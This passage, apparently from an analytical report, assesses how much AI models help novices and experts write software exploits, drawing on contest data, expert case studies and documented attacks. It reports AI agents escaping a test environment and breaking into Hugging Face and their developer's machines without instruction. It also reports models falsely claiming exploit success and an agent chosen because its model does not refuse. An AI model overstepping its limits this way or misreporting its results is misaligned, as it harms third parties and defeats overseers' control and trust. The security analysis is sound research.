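In one hacking contest, by contrast, elite teams appeared to gain the most from AI. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges over 72 hours. It reports that AI let elite teams complete up to 4.1 times as much, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes weaker outcomes for less skilled teams.

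Hack The Box found that 73.3% of AI-assisted teams in a hacking contest completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. The teams chose for themselves whether to enter with AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they registered as either human-only or AI-agent teams. Some of the gap may come from differences between teams that can set up an agent for a contest and teams that can't.

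Reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a compiled program works without its source code, is closer to exploit development. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) reports that novices with AI understood programs about as well as experts. The novices did worst when they used AI to look for flaws, because false reports damaged their trust and performance.

### Chrome exploits with less supervision

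Case reports from experts show where people had to step in, but none compares the result with the same expert working without AI. In April 2026, a researcher at the security company Hacktron spent a week getting Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit a chat app that contained an outdated copy of Chrome. The work used 2.3 billion tokens, which cost $2,283, and took about 20 hours of the researcher's time, according to Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*.

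The researcher describes the job as purely operational: noticing when Opus was repeating itself, ending hopeless sessions and suggesting better targets. The researcher never used the debugger or explained how V8 works. Over 22 sessions, Opus tried 27 approaches that failed.

The researcher contributed more than this description suggests. He or she chose an app whose main window had no process sandbox, which reduced the number of flaws the exploit needed from three to two. According to Hacktron, the researcher also eventually picked the first flaw, because Opus had explored it without identifying it as the easiest. The researcher chose the second flaw too, an already disclosed way out of V8's internal sandbox. These decisions helped Opus 4.6 get past a barrier that had stopped the newer Opus 4.7 in its uncoached ExploitBench runs, though those runs used a different version of V8.

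Three months later, Hacktron gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a similar task on a much more recent version of Chrome. The model had to choose useful flaws from V8's published security fixes. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that the model finished in three days for $1,597, with few nudges. It used about 2.1 billion tokens, nearly as many as Opus had, so it mainly saved human attention.

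GPT-5.6 delegated much of the work to 74 additional agents. It also dropped bad ideas once the evidence was against them, which earlier models had needed a person to do. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Medium, a lower setting of the same OpenAI model, stalled before they could read and write memory outside V8's sandbox.

Hacktron concludes that exploit development as a human skill is "dead" for anyone who can afford enough computing. One successful run is weak evidence for that, especially since the task did not include escaping Chrome's process sandbox. The security company Calif used five flaws in a longer attack that also took control of Chrome's graphics process. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that this took three months of part-time work, ending in June 2026. Gemini, Claude and Codex did most of the work, but the team was stuck for a while on address randomization.

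An exploit that works in a test can still fail on the real target. In *Breaking into PostHog*, Jaiswal describes an attack on a server run by the analytics company PostHog. Opus 4.6 wrote an exploit that worked in Jaiswal's lab but failed on the production server, where one piece of data was at a different position in memory. Jaiswal switched to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released around that time, and it solved the problem after a lot of back-and-forth. The whole project took about 36 hours.

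Jaiswal later gave the same exploit task to other models. Grok 4.5 completed it in under two hours without a hint, although it had stalled on the more recent version of Chrome that Hacktron used. How much expert help a model needs therefore depends heavily on the target.

The open-weight models in Jaiswal's test showed that an expert is also useful for checking a model's work. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeatedly reported that it had escaped V8's sandbox when it hadn't. GLM 5.2 sometimes hard-coded addresses that the exploit should have calculated, while Kimi 2.7 reported its failures. None of the three completed the exploit, even with hints.

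### Calif and Apple's memory tagging

Apple spent five years building Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), which combines memory tagging in the processor with other defences. In May 2026, Calif announced the first public exploit to corrupt a Mac's kernel memory with MIE switched on. It gave an ordinary user full control of a machine with Apple's M5 chip.

Calif found the flaws on 25 April and had a working exploit by 1 May. Claude Mythos Preview helped find them and assisted throughout. Calif says the model found them quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past such a new defence without human help was difficult, so the team's experts handled that part. Calif sells security work, and its account doesn't show how long the same team would have needed without AI.

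After Apple repaired the flaws, Calif published them as a challenge for people, AI models and mixed teams. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) explains that one flaw leaks kernel memory and the other makes the kernel treat one kind of data as another. Calif kept its own method secret at first, so competitors knew which flaws to use but not how to get past the defences.

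*Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026), published in August, describes an early attempt by an agent using the open-weight model Kimi K3. The agent worked for 43 active hours over five days. It could write to kernel memory and read some parts of it, but did not gain full control.

Suiche left the technical choices to the agent but reviewed its work, for example by telling it when an approach wouldn't work. The agent spent two days trying to find where its own data was in memory. It was running on a quiet virtual machine, where the leak rarely revealed anything useful, and one of its own tools was erasing the little that did appear. It was also slow to accept that some attempts would succeed only by luck.

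The agent wrote the account itself and described the remaining work as "real but boring". It had not finished that work, so its judgement may be unreliable. Its result is also hard to compare with Calif's, because the agent used a virtual machine and Calif succeeded on a real Mac.

There seems to be no public account of a later model turning these two flaws into full control without human help. Calif lists further Apple research up to the end of September, including two remote Mac exploits produced in four hours, but none of the summaries describes an unaided bypass of MIE. OpenAI's October run gives some reason to expect such a bypass, since its agents devised exploitation techniques that were new to specialists, but they did so on Linux, which doesn't show that they could get past Apple's defences.

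### What novices have obtained

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that engineers at the company with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to find flaws that would let them run code remotely. The engineers left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

This shows that a person without exploit skills can get an exploit from a strong enough model. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers took part, what they targeted or how often the model failed. Engineers at an AI company also know how to run an agent and can ask specialist colleagues for help, so they are a favourable sample of novices.

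Between February and April 2025, the security company Forescout tested more than 50 models under more ordinary conditions, imitating an opportunistic attacker with some familiarity with the work. Of these models, 66% failed the easier of two exploit tasks and 93% failed the harder one. Successful models needed a person to interpret errors and steer them away from methods that could not work on the program. Forescout warned that confident wrong answers would mislead inexperienced attackers most.

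In 2026, Forescout repeated the tasks with eight newer models, running them as agents with simple prompts. Four completed the easier task on their own, and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, also completed the harder one. The improvement came from both better models and the change to agents, but the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

The new set-up did not help every model. Gemini 3 Pro failed the harder task, which an older Gemini had completed in 2025 with a researcher's help. Forescout saw that small command errors led the model away from its plan, and a person might have corrected those errors.

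These tasks were easy compared with exploiting real software. Each used a small training program, one with a stack overflow and the other with a format string flaw, the two types of flaw whose exploitation Avgerinos and colleagues had automated in 2011.

Forescout also gave each of the eight models five runs to find a critical flaw in an old version of OpenNDS, software for login pages on public Wi-Fi networks.

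- Five of the 40 runs found a genuine flaw of the right kind, three of them with Opus 4.6.
- Twenty-eight runs reported flaws that were false or did not meet the requirement.
- Seven runs found nothing.

A user who believed every report would have been wrong 85% of the time. Kimi K2.5 failed in this way in all five of its runs, although it had solved both exploit tasks. Opus 4.6, however, found a previously unknown flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed.

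An AI agent can sometimes do the checking instead of an expert. In a later search of OpenNDS, Forescout gave a separate agent a running copy of the program and six reported flaws. The agent rejected four, and the other two were real. But someone had to know the check was needed and set it up.

Many people fall between novice and expert. Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the security company STAR Labs, had not worked on the Linux kernel before the internship, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*. Lee used AI to find a flaw in the kernel, trigger it and improve the timing of the exploit. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (July 2026), Lee wrote that AI sped up the work but had clear blind spots, and that human judgement was still crucial for fine-tuning.

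According to Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit*, the exploit worked ten times in a row on one version of Linux. This suggests it was at least 74% reliable on that version, but it contained fixed addresses, so it would probably need changes to work on another.

Refusals can also limit how much AI helps novices. Half of the AI users in RAND's trial had at least one request refused, and GPT-5.3-Codex refused both of Forescout's exploit tasks. Suiche's agent used Kimi K3 because that model did not refuse security work. Refusals therefore limit people less if they can find and run such a model.

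### Who gains more

If AI multiplies expertise, experts should gain most, because they choose better targets and notice false success. If it replaces expertise, novices should gain most, because they had none. Both can be true of different models. Suppose people attempt an exploit with these chances of success:

| | Without AI | With a weaker model | With a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 5% | 70% |
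| Expert | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The weaker model raises the novice's success rate by 5 percentage points and the expert's by 30. The stronger model raises the novice's by 70 and the expert's by 50, since the expert has less room to improve. The expert still succeeds more often than the novice in every column.

These numbers are invented, but the evidence follows a similar pattern. Opus 4.6 could solve RAND's challenges and Forescout's training programs from simple prompts, so a novice could have gained a lot from it. On Chrome, the same model needed 20 hours of expert supervision, so a novice would probably have gained nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra later needed much less supervision on Chrome, but a novice using a less capable model would still have been stuck.

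AI can also save experts time, which success rates don't measure. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that AI will relieve the shortage of experts, which has been the main limit on cyber operations. An organisation with a few experts may benefit most. If supervising an exploit takes two hours instead of 20, one person can supervise ten times as many.

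The class of flaw matters because it affects what a novice could do before AI and how easily the novice can check the result. Novices already had automatic tools such as sqlmap for simple injection flaws, so AI may add less there than it does for memory corruption. HackerOne, which sells security testing, found that AI agents did well at methodical searches for misconfigurations such as default passwords, leaving human testers more time for complex attacks.

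Agents need more guidance when a web target is less clearly defined. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten challenges based on real flaws. The models did well when told where to look and worse with less direction. According to SC Media, the study found that agents tended to repeat a failed method while people changed approach, and concluded that it worked best to have people direct and AI carry out the work. That conclusion is based on models from 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was much better at changing approach.

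Memory corruption probably offers novices the largest potential gain from AI, because they could do almost none of the work before and a program can check the result. They gain this only if the model can complete every stage, since a novice cannot take over halfway. In May 2026, the expert's contribution was still decisive against a new defence such as Apple's.

A novice may not be able to tell whether the agent has successfully exploited a logic flaw. In Yang and colleagues' test, fewer than half of the attacks that Opus 4.8 submitted broke the intended rule. Someone who knows the business may be better at spotting these mistakes than an exploit developer. An accountant, for example, might recognise a forbidden payment that a browser specialist would miss.

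## Real attacks that used AI-written exploits

Real attacks are much less well documented than tests. There are only a few public cases of attackers using AI to write or adapt an exploit, or of AI agents doing so outside their instructions. This count excludes other uses of AI, such as writing phishing emails or steering malware on a phone the attacker already controls.

### The zero-day that Google traced to AI

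In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning a mass attack on users of a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computers. Their exploit, a Python script, skipped the tool's second login step, which asks for more than a password.

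The exploit targeted a logic flaw, an exception a developer had written into the code that wrongly trusted certain requests. The exploit would have worked only against accounts whose usernames and passwords the criminals already had.

Google had high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think its own model, Gemini, was involved. The main evidence was the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, detailed help menus, many explanatory comments and a severity score the model had made up.

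This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have spotted the exception and asked a model to write the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that models are well suited to finding such flaws because they can compare what a developer seems to have intended with what the code permits, while older tools mostly look for crashes and unchecked input. It adds that models still struggle with the complicated access rules in large companies' software.

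The attack probably never succeeded. Google told the tool's maintainers about the flaw and thinks its discovery may have prevented the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably also interfered, and that a patch is available.

### What attackers do with AI

Google's report also describes state-backed groups using AI to study flaws. One group told Gemini to act as a security expert and review router software for flaws that would let an outsider run code without logging in. APT45, a group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check proofs of concept. Google does not link either group's prompts to a particular attack, so the prompts show what the groups were working on but not which exploits they obtained. Attackers most often used AI for research and troubleshooting.

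In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more autonomous operation, an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, AI agents mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws and moved through the networks. That summary does not name the classes of flaw.

By autumn 2026, attackers could download much of this tooling. ARTEX, a free framework for testing security with AI agents, came out in July. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* says that ARTEX's developer later stopped releasing the code, but copies were already circulating. The security company Censys found about 1,500 installations online, and roughly a tenth of those machines also ran at least one tool commonly used in attacks.

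The UK's NCSC described the results on 24 November in a blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used such frameworks (Martin, 2026). The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. The agents searched exhaustively and learned immediately from failed attempts, so they could find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

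Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the weaknesses were mostly default or leaked passwords, misconfigured infrastructure and poorly protected APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the attackers used neither new memory corruption flaws nor known flaws that companies had failed to patch. Many of these attacks therefore needed no exploit. An agent that logs in with a leaked password only saves the attacker the work of searching for a way in.

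This is close to what the NCSC forecast in May 2025. It expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions until 2027 by improving existing techniques, and not to create new kinds of attack.

### OpenAI's agents outside their test

The most detailed public account is of an attack that AI agents carried out without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, with safeguards against misuse switched off. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks.

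In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. They went from running code in one place to having administrator control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

OpenAI describes eight of the exploited flaws clearly enough to sort them by class, though the sorting takes some judgement.

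- Four were injection flaws or close relatives, in which data from outside decided what a program ran, unpacked, opened or contacted.
- Two were logic flaws in Artifactory, the service that supplied the agents with software packages. In one, the program issued administrator rights in return for a forged request.
- Two were memory corruption.

The agents also used passwords and access keys that people had left exposed on the internet, and an outside application that required no login.

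One of the two memory flaws leaked only a limited part of a Hugging Face server's memory. The other was in the Linux kernel, and agents used it on 19 July to take full control of a machine belonging to OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* says this attack was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. The kernel flaw was an out-of-bounds write, according to AhnLab's *Linux Kernel Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53362)*.

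The kernel flaw and an exploit for it were already public. The agents downloaded the exploit and adapted it to the machine they were on. Adapting an exploit can take substantial effort, but the agents did not have to work out for themselves how to turn a crash into control.

CISA added the kernel flaw and one of the Artifactory flaws to its KEV catalogue in August. SecurityWeek found no other reports of anyone exploiting the kernel flaw, so CISA may have listed it solely because of what AI agents did inside the company that built them.

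### The cases by class

| Case | Who or what attacked | Class of flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 campaign, reported November 2025 | An espionage group with AI agents | Not named in Palo Alto Networks' summary | Intrusions |
| Google's zero-day, reported May 2026 | Criminals | Logic flaw | Probably never worked on a victim |
| Artifactory at OpenAI, May to July 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Logic flaws, injection and its relatives | Internet access and administrator rights |
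| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Exposed passwords, injection and its relatives, one memory leak | Code run on 41 servers |
| Linux kernel at OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Memory corruption, with a public exploit | Full control of a machine |
| Attacks reported by the NCSC, from September 2026 | Various attackers with agent frameworks | Mostly misconfigurations and weak or leaked passwords | Intrusions and disruption |
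| European Commission, October 2026 | Unknown attackers with a public AI tool | Not disclosed | Several applications offline |

In the cases where people attacked others, no memory corruption exploit is known to be AI's work. The only AI-developed zero-day exploit that Google had attributed to criminals by May used a logic flaw. Controlled tests would suggest a different mix, since GPT-6 Astra exploited every V8 flaw in ExploitBench, while the agents in Yang and colleagues' test missed most logic flaws.

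The NCSC's publications show the same gap. The agency wrote that attackers were using familiar weaknesses, and about a week later it warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) that progress in the leading models changes the risks for every organisation.

### Do attackers need anything harder?

Attackers may have no reason to write difficult exploits. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says that most successful attacks still rely on known flaws, weak passwords and tricking people. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Two, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, need no software flaw. The other two, attacks on public-facing applications and on remote access services, could involve any class of flaw.

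OpenAI's agents help test this explanation, because nothing restricted their skill and they had been assigned to work on memory corruption. Once outside the test, they relied mainly on exposed passwords, injection and logic flaws. However, Hugging Face's systems process data and serve web requests, so the agents could probably reach more flaws of those kinds.

Easy flaws are also little help to spyware makers, who usually need to exploit memory corruption to get into a phone. If AI makes those exploits cheaper to develop, these companies have a strong incentive to use it, so the lack of public cases needs another explanation.

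### Are the strongest models out of reach?

When Google reported its zero-day, the public could not use the strongest model of the time, Claude Mythos Preview. The attackers the NCSC describes used cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a trade in such access, with software that automatically registers accounts and exploits free trials.

Customers banned by a developer can still buy access to its models through resellers, but they probably can't get around the developer's own filters. Those filters stopped GPT-5.5 completely in ExploitGym. So restrictions could well have kept AI-written memory corruption exploits rare in the first half of 2026.

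Restricted access explains less from August onwards, when anyone could download GLM 5.3, the model Epoch AI used to attack Firefox. If it had been the main obstacle, such exploits should begin to appear in attacks after that date. The NCSC had not seen any by late November, but three months is a short time for attackers to build a working set-up, use it and get caught.

### Would anyone notice?

Investigators recognise some kinds of AI use much more easily than others. Google identified its case from comments and formatting in a readable script. A criminal could delete the comments. A memory corruption exploit may reach the victim as an image file or compiled code, which would show little of the author's style.

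How attackers use AI also affects how easily they are detected. The frameworks in the NCSC's account send so many requests that they are easy to spot, though the agency warns that later ones may be less noticeable. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that after tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, Hugging Face could tell that an agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. If an agent develops an exploit on a private copy of the software and a person then sends it once, the attack leaves no such trail of automated requests.

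Differences in detection alone could produce the observed mix. Suppose attackers used AI to write 50 web exploits and 50 memory corruption exploits in a year. If investigators recognised AI's role in one in five of the web exploits and one in 50 of the memory corruption exploits, the record would contain ten AI-written web exploits and one AI-written memory corruption exploit.

### How many cases become public?

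Victims often say little about how attackers got in. The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October but confirmed it only on 19 November, after Politico reported it. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) says that a spokesperson blamed a publicly available AI tool but would not name it. Politico reported that the tool was ARTEX. The Commission has not disclosed which weakness the attackers used, and Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) quotes a security expert who expected that investigators were still looking for it.

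OpenAI disclosed far more, which distorts the record in another way. Eight of the nine individual flaws that can be sorted by class come from its report, so percentages calculated from the table would mostly describe one company's agents in one summer.

The ninth is Google's zero-day, the only case here in which a human attacker's AI-developed exploit can be matched to a particular flaw. One case is too few to estimate how often attackers use AI to exploit each class of flaw. Even if there were ten such cases and none involved memory corruption, memory corruption could still plausibly account for as much as 26% of such exploits.
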